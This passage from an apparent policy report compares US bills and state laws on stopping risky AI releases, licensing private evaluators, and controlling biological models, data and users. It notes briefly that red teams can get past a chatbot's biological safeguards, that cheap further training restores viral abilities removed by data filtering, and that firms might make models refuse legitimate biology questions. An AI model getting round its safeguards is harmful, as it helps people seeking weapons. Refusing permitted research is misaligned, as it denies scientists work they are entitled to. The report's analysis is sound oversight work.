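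| Penalty | Up to $1 million a day, or $10 million for violating an order; prison for wilful violations of an order | At least $1 million a day | Penalties to be set, and loss of access to federal money |
| Biological expertise | Panels on specific risks may advise on licensing private evaluators; none required for a stop order | National laboratories, though the bill does not require biologists | Biological testing is central; staffing left to the regulator |
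| Accountability | Congress receives each order within three days and reports twice a year | Annual recommendations to Congress; ends after seven years | Would depend on the statute |

### A model that crosses a biological threshold

Suppose a very large developer has trained a chatbot with 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Four weeks before the planned release, the developer's own tests show that the model gives novices meaningful help in making a known pathogen when its safeguards are off. The safeguards block most dangerous answers, but a skilled red team can get past them.

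Under the FRONTIER Act, the company would first consult its own published plan, which must explain how it decides whether to release a model. It would not have to tell the government within 72 hours, because the bill's list of critical safety incidents covers events such as stolen parameters, loss of control and harm that has already happened, but not crossing a biological threshold. The Commerce Department might learn of the result from a quarterly report or from the company's independent verification organization, which would have to alert the secretary if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Otherwise, the department might not find out until the company published its report on the day of release.

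If the secretary did find out in time, he or she could stop the release with a provisional order. The secretary would normally have to warn the company and let it fix the problem first, but could skip this step by explaining in writing why there was no time. The company would then have 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary would have 30 days to hold it and decide. Provisional orders expire after 45 days at most, so by then the secretary would need to issue a final order with written findings or let the release go ahead.

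A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after making new findings. The company could challenge it in federal court in Washington. The order would have to state what would end it, so the company would know what to fix. The company could also strengthen its safeguards and ask the secretary to withdraw the order, and the secretary would have to answer within 14 days.

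Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could have asked for the model's parameters well before the company discovered the problem. Biologists at a national laboratory might have found it first and could have compared the model's answers with classified knowledge of how weapons programmes fail. The department would have sent the company a report identifying the risk. If the company had cooperated, it could probably still have released the model on schedule, and officials who wanted to stop it would have had to rely on export controls or persuasion.

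The Belfer Center's framework would require biological tests before release, and the result would trigger further duties. The regulator could run its own red team and examine the company's argument that its safeguards were good enough. It might require better filters or identity checks for sensitive uses, but the regulations would determine whether it could delay the model's release until these were in place.

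The Senate bill would probably give officials the best information about this model, and the House bill would give them the most power to act on it. There is no obvious reason one law could not do both. Such a law would need a deadline for the tests and a duty to report, before release, any result above a biological threshold.

### Drug approval

Supporters of advance approval often point to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, Congress first required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs. Under that law, an application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Around 1960 an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept thalidomide off the American market by repeatedly finding its application incomplete. The drug caused severe birth defects in other countries,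 and in 1962 Congress barred companies from selling new drugs without the agency's approval.

Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, was able to keep thalidomide off the US market because the company had to supply the evidence, she was able to judge it, and the company could not lawfully sell the drug without her approval. A law could require the developer of a closed model to supply evidence and wait for a regulator's approval, but the regulator would find the evidence harder to judge. A drug company can test a product on the people who will use it and count how many get better or worse. Nobody can run a trial in which terrorists use a chatbot, and the trials that used novices instead have been inconclusive.

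Drugs also stay the same after approval, whereas a developer may update a model every few weeks and a customer can connect it to new tools. A regulator would have to decide which changes required a new review, so the FRONTIER Act directs the under secretary to define a "substantial modification".

The FDA aims to review a standard application in about ten months, which is longer than the estimated lag between closed and open models. An open model with similar abilities could therefore appear during the review, possibly from a country where the regulator has no power. The FDA's rule for starting human trials may be a better precedent. A company submits its plans and may begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would give officials time for benchmarks and red-teaming without letting them delay a release by doing nothing.

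The way the FDA weighs benefits against risks is harder to copy. A patient who takes a drug bears most of the risk and gets most of the benefit, but a biological attack could harm people who never used the model. The FRONTIER Act nevertheless defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it is enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model provided $50 billion in benefits a year and had a 1% annual chance of contributing to a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $10 billion a year, so the model would meet the standard. A $1 billion filter that halved the risk would save $5 billion a year on average, yet the definition, read literally, would not require it. A better standard would require every further safeguard that is worth its cost.

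### Nuclear licensing

Nuclear reactors are easier to regulate than frontier models. A reactor stays in one place, where inspectors can work, while a model can be copied onto another computer. A reactor also takes years to build and needs fuel that few facilities can make. The Belfer Center makes a similar point about nuclear weapons, which need special materials that are difficult to produce and leave traces governments can detect. Biology has no equivalent to these materials.

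The largest closed models share some of these features. They need huge data centres, and only a few companies can afford to train them, so a licensing body could identify most of them in advance. But these limits do not apply to published models or small biological models.

The history of the American nuclear regulator is more useful than its technical methods. Until the mid-1970s, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promoting the industry weakened the commission's safety regulation, and Congress moved regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president appoints its five members to fixed terms, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than three may belong to the same party.

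Neither bill follows this example. The Commerce Department would regulate companies whose growth it promotes, and the Energy Department, which inherited much of the old commission's work, also develops AI for its own research. A separate commission would avoid that conflict, but it would take longer to set up and could not use the national laboratories as easily. Congress could compromise by keeping the testing in an existing department and giving the final decision to an official with a fixed term.

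### Slower research and capture by large companies

One objection to all these designs is that they would slow research. Representative Scott Franklin, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, replies that the Act covers only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). This is broadly true of the heavier duties, but the reporting rules and the stop power apply to any developer above the computing threshold.

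A provisional order followed by one final order would delay a model by at most 135 days. Developing a new medicine commonly takes a decade or more, and researchers could keep using older models during the delay. The greater harm might come from companies making their models refuse legitimate biology questions to avoid any chance of an order. The government could reduce that risk by making clear that giving vetted scientists access counts in a company's favour.

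The Belfer Center argues that good regulation helps innovation by building trust. It cites surveys in which more than 60% of Americans did not trust companies to develop AI responsibly. But these surveys do not show that people would use AI more if the government regulated it. The Belfer Center also accepts that excessive rules can make companies less competitive.

Large companies might also shape the rules to suit themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds some evidence of this in OpenAI's rival proposal, which is much more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, measurement methods or the bodies that would assess models. Exempting smaller developers makes it harder to use the rules against new competitors, but large developers could still influence the regulator, which will probably need to hire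 their former employees.

Anthropic's proposal has the same weakness. The Institute compares it to the Federal Aviation Administration's system for testing aircraft. That agency let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification of the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. An AI regulator would therefore need enough experts of its own to repeat the most important tests, even if companies or private evaluators did the rest.

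### Political misuse and a single point of failure

A stop power could also become a way to punish a company that the president dislikes. This worry has been more than theoretical since June 2026, and the FRONTIER Act would give the power to the same official who sent the letter to Anthropic. As protections, the bill would require the secretary to explain the order, show the company the information behind it and prove at a hearing that the evidence was adequate. Congress would see the order within three days.

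These are improvements on a confidential letter, but they may come too late. The June controls lasted 18 days. A company under a provisional order of that length could request a hearing, but the order might end before the secretary had to decide. Courts could hear only constitutional claims against the order, because other court review begins with a final order. Legion, the customer that sued over the June controls, might have had no case under the bill. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer. A final order needs a technical assessment only if the secretary has published methods for making one, and the bill does not require the secretary to publish any.

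A court could review provisional orders within a few days without deciding the whole case, as judges do with emergency requests in other fields. Judges can examine classified evidence in private. Review would delay the response to a real emergency only if the judge suspended the order while considering it, which the law could forbid.

Giving one official all the power also creates a risk of inaction. If the commerce secretary failed to act, whether because of bad advice or pressure from a company, no other federal official could stop a model on the same ground. This matters particularly in biology, where the officials most likely to notice a problem work for the health, defence and energy departments. Congress could let any of them formally request an order, and could require the secretary to answer in writing within a few days.

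## Proposals for licensed private evaluators

An official with the power to stop a model needs someone to test it first, and CAISI has few people to do it. One way around that shortage is to license private evaluators and require developers to hire them. Private firms can pay higher salaries than government, and officials would supervise a few evaluators instead of testing every model themselves.

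### The idea of a regulatory market

Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield, a scholar of law and economics, proposed a market of licensed private regulators in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020). Government would decide what outcome it wants and license several regulators, which could be companies or non-profits. Each developer would have to buy the services of a regulator of its choice, which would work out how to achieve the outcome. A later version, *Regulatory Markets* (2023), would let government authorise the regulators to impose requirements on their clients and collect fines. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that Clark went on to co-found Anthropic, one of the companies such a scheme would regulate.

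The evaluators are supposed to compete on cost and efficiency, but not on how well they achieve the public goal. Government has to hold them all to the same standard, or developers will gradually move to the most lenient one. Officials can do this when they can observe the outcome, such as smoke from a chimney, but biological catastrophes are too rare to serve as a measure. If a careful evaluator leaves a 0.1% chance of disaster each year and a careless one leaves 1%, the chance of ten years without a disaster is about 99% with the first and 90% with the second. Officials could therefore learn little from a clean record about which evaluator is better, and would have to check the evaluators' work directly.

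### From licence to loss of licence

The FRONTIER Act, the bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would put a version of this idea into federal law. Its independent verification organizations would have less power than Clark and Hadfield's regulators. The organizations could recommend changes and refer violations to prosecutors, but they could not fine anyone.

To get a licence, an organisation would submit a plan to the under secretary of commerce for AI security. The plan would describe its tests, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep its methods up to date. The under secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every element of the plan was adequate.

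A very large developer would then hire one of the licensed organisations and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The developer could impose security rules to protect trade secrets, but the evaluator would have to report any material limit on what it could examine. The evaluator would carry out its assessment continuously and include models that only the developer's staff use.

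At least every six months, the evaluator would send a report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would carry out any recommended fixes, and the evaluator would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate. If new information overturned a favourable finding, the evaluator would have to report this within seven days.

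The bill does not itself require the developer to adopt the recommendations. The under secretary would define by regulation when corrective action is mandatory. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

An evaluator would lose its licence if it departed seriously from its plan, lost its independence or relied on methods that new technology had made obsolete. It would also lose its licence if the models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had reported the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to document problems, though it might also lead them to recommend every conceivable fix to protect their licences.

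An evaluator's main risk would be losing its licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. Few firms would take the work without some protection, since one disaster could bankrupt them. But immunity this broad would remove a legal risk that keeps auditors careful in other fields.

The duty to hire an evaluator would begin at least a year after the under secretary licensed the first evaluator with capacity to take a client, and would never begin if no evaluator qualified. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, would report each year on whether there were enough evaluators and how independent they were.

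### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a year later. The requirement applies to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

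The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, examines its internal controls and recommends improvements, according to Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026). Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must give it to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. It must also publish a summary and a redacted version.

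Checking whether a developer followed its own safety plan is a narrower job than the one the FRONTIER Act would give to independent verification organizations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* requires developers to write and follow a safety plan, which must also cover risks from a company's internal use of its models. But the developer chooses the risk thresholds in the plan. Suppose a plan calls for stronger safeguards only if a model makes novices five times as likely to complete a dangerous procedure, and tests show that a new model makes them three times as likely. An auditor could truthfully report that the developer had followed its plan, but an independent verification organization would have to judge whether the fivefold threshold was adequate.

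The FRONTIER Act's annual audit of large developers would be much like the Illinois one. The bill seems inconsistent about whether the under secretary would see the whole audit report, because one provision calls for a redacted copy and another for an unredacted copy of anything the developer redacts. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the bill would override some state rules on auditing, so it might end the Illinois audit.

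### California's voluntary system

Two related bills became law in California on 9 September 2026. The signed text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to write criteria for designating independent verification organizations. Once designated, they must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their methods and any relevant changes in their funding. But no developer has to hire one, and the Office of Senator McNerney, the bill's author, describes the framework as voluntary.

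An earlier version of the bill gave developers a strong reason to volunteer. If a privately certified model later injured someone, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff showed otherwise. Under the signed law, an audit is only one piece of relevant evidence. Legislators also dropped a requirement that applicants explain how they would deal with biological threats, among other dangers. The final text omits the standards commission that the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described in its analysis.

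From the start of 2029, the companion law requires anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law to register (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). Auditors may not review their own work, negotiate for a job with a client during the audit, or have financial interests that would impair their judgment. An earlier draft also barred them from joining a client within 12 months of the audit, but the signed law does not. The auditor gives the report to the client and has no general duty to send it to the state. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct the violation.

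To register, auditors must supply information about themselves but don't have to pass a test. At a hearing on an earlier draft, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because nobody had agreed on objective standards for AI audits, according to a summary by Citizen Portal. Legislators seem to have accepted part of her point, since the signed law requires auditors to follow recognised standards only where appropriate ones exist.

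Together, the two laws regulate evaluators but create little demand for them. Cooley notes that California's law on frontier models does not require developers to undergo independent audits.

### Embedded evaluators and a biological version

In September 2026 Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to accepting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same. An evaluator working inside a company could notice a dangerous ability during training, months before an external auditor would receive the finished model. But the pledges are voluntary, so each company can decide which evaluators to admit, what they may see and whether they may tell anyone else.

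The Belfer Center proposes applying the regulatory market to biology, with licensed auditors who would enforce biosecurity safeguards in frontier models using technical standards from NIST or CAISI. Once the system was working in the United States, the government would seek to extend it through treaties. If these auditors could actually enforce safeguards, they would have more power than the FRONTIER Act's evaluators.

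| Scheme | Who must take part | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, independent verification | Very large developers | Developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Under secretary and developer together; the public sees a redacted version |
| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Large and very large developers | Developer | Developer | Developer first, then officials and the public |
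| Illinois | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developer | Presumably the developer | Developer first, then state officials; the public sees a redacted version |
| California | Nobody | Client | Client | Client |
| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Left to the company | Left to the company | Left to the company |
| Belfer Center | Frontier developers | Presumably the developer, from a licensed list | Presumably the developer | Presumably government, at least in part |

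### What biology adds

Few private firms have the virologists and laboratories needed for the biological part of this work. The FRONTIER Act would let evaluators subcontract to specialists, who would have to meet the same rules on qualifications, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. This would help evaluators that have no biologists, but if they all hired the same two or three biosecurity groups, they would miss the same problems, and developers would have little real choice between them. The rules on independence could further reduce the number of qualified evaluators, because the people who know most about testing frontier models probably learned it by working with the companies that make them.

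The six-month reporting cycle is also too short for a laboratory trial like that of Hong and colleagues. Evaluators could use quicker tests for most reports and share the cost of an occasional laboratory trial covering several companies' models at once.

Publishing the results is also difficult, because a report that described exactly how testers got a model to explain a dangerous step could help an attacker. The FRONTIER Act therefore lets developers leave out information to protect public safety or national security, and the under secretary can review redactions that other officials consider excessive. The public might then learn that a weakness existed but not whether the evaluator had done good work, so concern for their reputations would give evaluators less incentive to be honest.

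Evaluators also have a commercial reason to keep their best methods from rivals, even though an attack that works on one company's model may work on another's. The under secretary could require evaluators, as a condition of their licence, to share such findings through a secure channel.

Only people with security clearances can run tests that draw on classified knowledge of weapons programmes. Private firms can employ such people, but a government agency normally has to sponsor them, and the checks take time. The bill's licensing provisions do not mention clearances. A government team, perhaps drawn from the TRAINS taskforce, could instead run the classified tests itself and tell the evaluator only whether the model passed.

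### Auditors who depend on their clients

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides unusually good evidence about auditors whose clients choose and pay them. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors had reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when about 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit.

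The researchers then changed the system for about half of 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, rechecked some of their readings and later paid them more for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants polluted less.

The researchers made these changes together, so the effect of each one is unknown. A pollution reading is easier to recheck than a judgment about whether a chatbot's biological safeguards are adequate. Leniency could therefore be a bigger problem in AI evaluation, because an evaluator could be lenient without reporting a number that anyone could prove false.

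In most of the schemes above, developers choose and pay their evaluators, as the factories did. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's rules for annual audits forbid fees that depend on the result. But an auditor who hopes the client will rehire it next year has a reason to be lenient even when the fee is fixed.

The small number of frontier developers makes this conflict of interest worse, because an evaluator with few clients has less to lose if it is caught being lenient. Suppose an evaluator earns $10 million a year from each client, and a harsh report has a 50% chance of losing it that client. The harsh report then costs it an average of $5 million in annual revenue. If the evaluator has three clients and would lose its licence and all three of them if officials caught it being lenient, honesty pays when the chance of being caught is above one in six. With only one client, the chance has to be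 above one in two.

The obvious remedy is for government to assign the evaluators and pay them from a common fund. The FRONTIER Act would charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could finance evaluations the same way. But developers who could not choose their evaluators could not reward the more efficient ones, and much of the competition that Clark and Hadfield wanted would disappear. Fathom, an advocacy group that the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) lists as the source of that bill, praises the FRONTIER Act because it licenses competing organisations and lets them improve their methods. A reasonable compromise would let developers choose an evaluator for most of the work but have government assign one for the biological tests, where a lenient report could do the most harm.

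Rechecking an evaluator's findings is easier to arrange. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce them. This assessment would be most useful if a different evaluator did it.

Other remedies concern the evaluators' own staff, who may hold shares in AI companies or hope to return to them. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* suggests making staff sell such investments, keeping people who recently worked in the industry off evaluators' boards, and capping the proportion of staff with an industry background. A cap would be hardest to meet when hiring machine-learning engineers and should matter less for virologists, few of whom have worked at an AI company.

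### The work that government would keep

The FRONTIER Act's test of benefits against risks would leave a private evaluator to weigh possible medicines against the chance of an epidemic, which is not a technical question. Evaluators can measure how much a model helps a novice, but officials who answer to the public should decide how much biological risk is acceptable.

Government also has to judge the evaluators. An official reading a licence application would need to know whether a proposed test could measure a model's ability to help someone grow a virus, or only its familiarity with virology textbooks. The official would also have to notice when a test had become too easy for new models, and choose which results to recheck. California has assigned the choice of evaluators to an agency that mostly manages the state's administration, so the agency will need outside scientists to do this well.

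When an evaluator reports a serious danger, someone in government has to understand the report quickly enough to act on it. If the developer disputes the finding, officials may have to repeat the test themselves, and in biology this could require classified information or a secure laboratory. This work takes fewer people than testing every model, but they have to be at least as skilled as the evaluators they supervise. If a government licensed evaluators because it could not hire any experts, it would be unable to judge which evaluators were competent.

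A market for evaluation also needs clients who can pay, and many of the university teams that build biological AI models could not afford an evaluator. None of these proposals clearly requires these teams to hire one.

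## Proposals for controlling biological AI models, their training data and their users

University teams also fall outside most of the other proposals. Laws for frontier developers usually select models by computing power and companies by revenue or spending, and biological AI models and their developers rarely reach these thresholds. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* (2026) covers 1,196 models released since September 2024. For the models whose training compute could be estimated, it ranged from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations. The FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill both start at 10²⁶, a hundred times the top of that range.

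A lower computing threshold for biological models, like the 10²³ operations in Biden's revoked order, would cover the largest of them. But Epoch AI thinks the supply of good data limits these models more than computing power does, so a small model trained on rare data could be more worrying than a large one trained on common data.

Universities produced most of the models in the survey, although companies are far more prominent among the 72 that Epoch AI classes as notable. University teams usually have no AI revenue, so laws that apply only to developers with such revenue would usually not cover them. The EU's AI Act exempts models used only for scientific research, according to Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues' *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* (2025).

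Many developers also give up control of their models on release. Developers published the parameters of 23% of the models and the code for running 58%. Only 3.8% were available solely through an API, which lets people use a model while it stays on the developer's computers. About one in five models was made by further training an existing model.

Epoch AI found documented safeguards for 95% of frontier language models but only 1.4% of the other models it reviewed, or about 17. Roughly six of the 17 had dangerous sequences removed from their training data, and perhaps one had a filter on requests or outputs. These figures do not show whether the safeguards work. The low rate is not alarming in itself, because the Global Risk Index suggests that most biological models pose no substantial risk. An overseer would first have to identify the few risky models among more than a thousand.

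### Choosing which models to assess

Pannu and colleagues would select models by their "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could help someone create an agent capable of causing a pandemic. Examples include predicting which changes would make a virus spread more easily or escape immunity. They adapted their list of these capabilities from the 2024 US policy on risky laboratory research. When they published the list, scientists had fully achieved and validated only one of their examples, the design of viral variants that evade immunity.

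They prefer capabilities to a list of pathogens because biologists increasingly combine parts of different organisms, and the result may not match anything on a list. Lists still work well for controlling access to physical organisms. They would also test first whether a model helps with transmissible agents, because a toxin can kill many people but does not spread from one victim to the next.

Once capabilities are listed, someone still has to turn each one into a test, decide in advance what result would be unacceptable, and say what the developer must do if a model produces that result.

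Bloomfield, Pannu and colleagues, in *AI and biosecurity*, set out a legal process for this in 2024. Congress would authorise a federal agency to examine a narrow class of models before release, whoever had paid for them. A model would qualify in either of two ways:

- its developer used a very large amount of computing power, for example more than 10²⁶ operations, and very large quantities of biological sequences or structures
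- its developer used less computing power but trained it on especially sensitive data that is not widely available

The agency would test the model and compare the results with thresholds set beforehand. It would then decide, with a presumption in favour of openness, whether to impose restrictions such as API-only access. None of the biological models with estimates in Epoch AI's survey comes near the computing figure, so for now nearly all the models that qualified for testing would do so under the data criterion.

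Jassi Pannu, a physician at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, made a similar proposal to a House subcommittee on 17 December 2025. *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology* (Pannu, 2025) asked Congress to let CAISI define the narrow class of biological models that pose risks to society. CAISI would need enough staff to revise the definition at least every six months. It would also develop tests and link the results to safety standards. For example, the standards might forbid publishing the code or parameters of a model that could design many kinds of working virus.

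The authority to define a class of models is weaker than the authority to test them or block their release. Congress would have to say separately who could order a university to hand over a model and what would happen if the university refused. CAISI would also need more biologists. Pannu did not set out an appeal process. A developer could probably challenge a final decision in federal court under the general law on agencies, but a lawsuit would be slow and expensive for a research group.

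Suppose a university team wants to train a genome model about as large as Evo 2 and publish its parameters. It plans to train the model on public genomes and on the university virologists' new measurements of how mutations help a human respiratory virus escape immunity. Training would use far too little computing to meet the computing criterion, but the new measurements would meet the data criterion. The agency would therefore test the model before release and might require the team to offer access only through an API.

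If the team left out the measurements, the model would meet neither criterion. Nobody would have to test it, even if it had been trained on every viral genome in the public databases.

### Reviewing a model before anyone trains it

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (Hanke, Rath and colleagues, 2026) proposes a review before training begins, because by the time a model is ready for testing, the team may have spent its grant and be eager to publish. A reasonable expectation that the model will have a capability of concern, or a plan to train it on sensitive pathogen data, would trigger the review. Reviewers would score the risks and benefits, combine the scores and recommend proportionate safeguards.

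An early review suits biological models better than chatbots. Scientists who build a model to predict immune escape know what they are trying to make, whereas a chatbot's developers may discover only after building it that it can help with weapons. The abilities of a broad genome model like the university's are harder to predict, because it could turn out to be good at many things.

The reviewers could ask the team to leave the virologists' measurements out of the training data, which would be easy before training and very hard afterwards. They could also get the team to agree to offer the model only to vetted users if later tests reveal a particular ability. As a last resort, they could recommend not building the model.

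The lead researcher would normally request the review, and a board at the university would help carry it out. Hanke and colleagues want reviews to be voluntary at first and, if they prove useful, mandatory for the riskiest models. Funders could require them sooner. The July 2026 research policy does not require them, because it does not cover most purely computational work.

The obvious weakness is that researchers who report their own projects may lose time or funding. Hanke and colleagues acknowledge this, and that few people know enough about AI, biology and national security to review projects. They suggest having at least two independent reviewers for each case and keeping an anonymous register of past decisions. A funder could also check every application for sensitive training data, which is easier to recognise than a capability the model does not have yet. While reviews remain voluntary,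 a researcher who disagreed with the outcome would have to use the university's or funder's own complaints procedure.

### Restricting the most sensitive data

Another approach is to control the data before it reaches any developer. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs). Data at each level could teach a model something more dangerous than data at the level below. Despite the similar name, the scale is unrelated to laboratory biosafety levels.

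| Level | Data covered, in general terms | Who could use it | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures that show the general patterns of viruses infecting animals, plants and other eukaryotes | Users under managed access | Access logs, download limits and alerts for unusual activity |
| BDL-2 | Data on traits such as host range and survival in the environment, for virus families that could cause animal pandemics | Users with accredited identities | As above, with hardware keys and hidden marks for tracing leaks |
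| BDL-3 | Data on transmission, severity and resistance to immunity or treatment, for virus families likely to infect people | Users with approval for a particular use | As above, inside a trusted research environment |
| BDL-4 | Data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more severe or better at evading immunity than known natural strains | Users who pass screening in advance | As above, with stricter identity checks and fuller records |

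In a trusted research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take away only results that someone has checked. OpenSAFELY, a platform for analysing patient records in England, already works this way. Training a large AI model inside such a system would be harder because it needs far more computing power.

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board, with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, to write the detailed rules. They want the legislation to cover privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants. The rules would specify virus families and quantities of data, so that researchers need not guess what a phrase like "reasonably anticipated" means. If Congress did not act quickly, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) could start with conditions on its own grants, though these would miss much private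 research.

A law that stopped privately funded scientists from publishing their own data would probably face a First Amendment challenge. Restrictions on data that the government had paid for or stored itself would be easier to defend. In her testimony, Pannu, who co-wrote the data proposal, asked Congress to have the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy formalise the system. That office could define the tiers, but it would be a poor choice for judging individual cases because the proposal calls for a neutral arbiter.

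At the university, the virologists would classify their data before collecting it. Data on immune escape in a human virus would probably fall under BDL-3, or BDL-4 if it showed how variants could outdo natural strains. A local or regional committee would check the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would handle the most worrying cases itself. The genome team would then apply to use the data.

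If the team got approval, it would have to train the model inside a trusted research environment. Under the proposal, no one should be able to take the parameters of a model trained on highly hazardous data out of such an environment. The team could publish a version trained only on public genomes, but not the version it had planned.

This proposal gives a refused researcher the clearest route of appeal, because either group could take an unfavourable decision to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included this in response to complaints about the NIH committees that control access to human genetic data. Those committees can take months to decide, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to appeal.

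### How much withholding data achieves

Like Evo 2's developers, the developers of ESM3, a protein model, left viral data out of training for its open version, which became worse at tasks involving viruses. Researchers later trained Evo 2 further on human viruses, but they had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so it was unclear how much of the lost ability they had restored.

For *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, including staff of the UK AI Security Institute, trained versions of the protein model ESM-2 from scratch at five sizes, with and without viral proteins. Leaving out the viral data weakened the models on viral proteins, as intended, and did almost no damage elsewhere. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change what a protein does. Larger models did better, but on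 viral proteins the gain from size was only 36% as large for models trained without viral data as for unfiltered models (95% interval 13% to 60%). On other proteins it was 99% as large.

But when Maiwald and colleagues trained the filtered models further on the missing proteins, the models recovered almost all the lost performance. The computing cost less than $80, even for the largest model, which had 3 billion parameters. Between the two largest models, this cost rose roughly in proportion to size. If that continued, restoring a model with 40 billion parameters, the size of Evo 2, would cost about $1,000. Genome models such as Evo 2 may behave differently, but the cost would have to be many times higher to stop a determined group.

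The price does not include finding the data or learning how to train a model, though viral protein data is easy to find because most of it is public. The experiments measured how well models handle viral proteins, and there is no accepted way to convert such a score into a risk of harm. Maiwald and colleagues trained each version only once and used a family of models that is weaker on viruses than some others.

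Even so, the finding is strong evidence that filtering alone cannot protect an open model when anyone can download the data its developer left out. It also offers some support for data controls. Removing particular virus families from the training data mostly affected the model's performance on those families, because it learned little about them from the others. Restricting data on a few families might therefore have a real effect, limited mostly to those families. The protection would be incomplete, since further training on permitted data also restored part of the model's lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins. Two members of the team, Aaron Maiwald and Oliver Crook, also helped to write the BDL proposal, so a replication by another group would be useful.

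### Checking the users

Managed access controls who can use a model but leaves its abilities intact. In January 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello that sorts biological tools into four risk levels. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by an academic at the University of Virginia, describes the framework. The lowest level includes tools such as one that predicts which proteins interact. The highest includes a model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens and validated with data on how they function.

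The developer first places the tool in one of the four levels, then chooses how to offer it. Checks on users depend on both decisions. The lowest level may require no checks, but they increase with risk until users have to document their project and show that an institution oversees it. Offering the tool through an API keeps any built-in safeguards in place and can widen access, since users don't need powerful computers of their own.

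If the university's model were trained on the virologists' measurements, it would closely resemble the example of a high-risk tool. A scientist at another university who wanted to use it would have to describe their project, prove their identity and show that their institution was responsible for the work. A version trained only on public genomes might need lighter checks. Publishing the parameters of either version would make the checks pointless.

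The team could run the checks itself or leave them to a platform that hosts models. No law requires these checks, so the framework depends on developers cooperating or on funders making it a condition of their grants. NTI suggests that funders also offer free or cheap computing to developers who follow the framework, which would help university teams that could not otherwise afford to vet users.

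A user refused by the host would have no legal right of appeal under a voluntary system. NTI wants platforms to apply transparent and consistent criteria, and treats fair access as one of its two main principles. Fair access is important for a capable scientist at a little-known institution, who may find it harder to prove a legitimate purpose than a less capable scientist at a famous one. A funder that required managed access could also require the host to give reasons for each refusal and have a second person review it.

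AI agents could make these checks less effective. The Frontier Model Forum warns that general-purpose agents may become able to approximate a restricted tool from published papers and open-source software, or to help users restore abilities that a developer removed. Managed access would then do less to stop someone with a good general-purpose model, though it would still slow down someone without one.

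### The open-science objection

Open data and models let scientists check each other's results and build on them cheaply. Restrictions burden every legitimate user, even though the attack they are meant to prevent may never happen. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a sceptical review, found that studies of the danger were at an early stage and often speculative. Since then, researchers have produced stronger evidence that pathogen data makes models better at tasks involving viruses, but there is still little evidence on how much such models would help someone cause harm.

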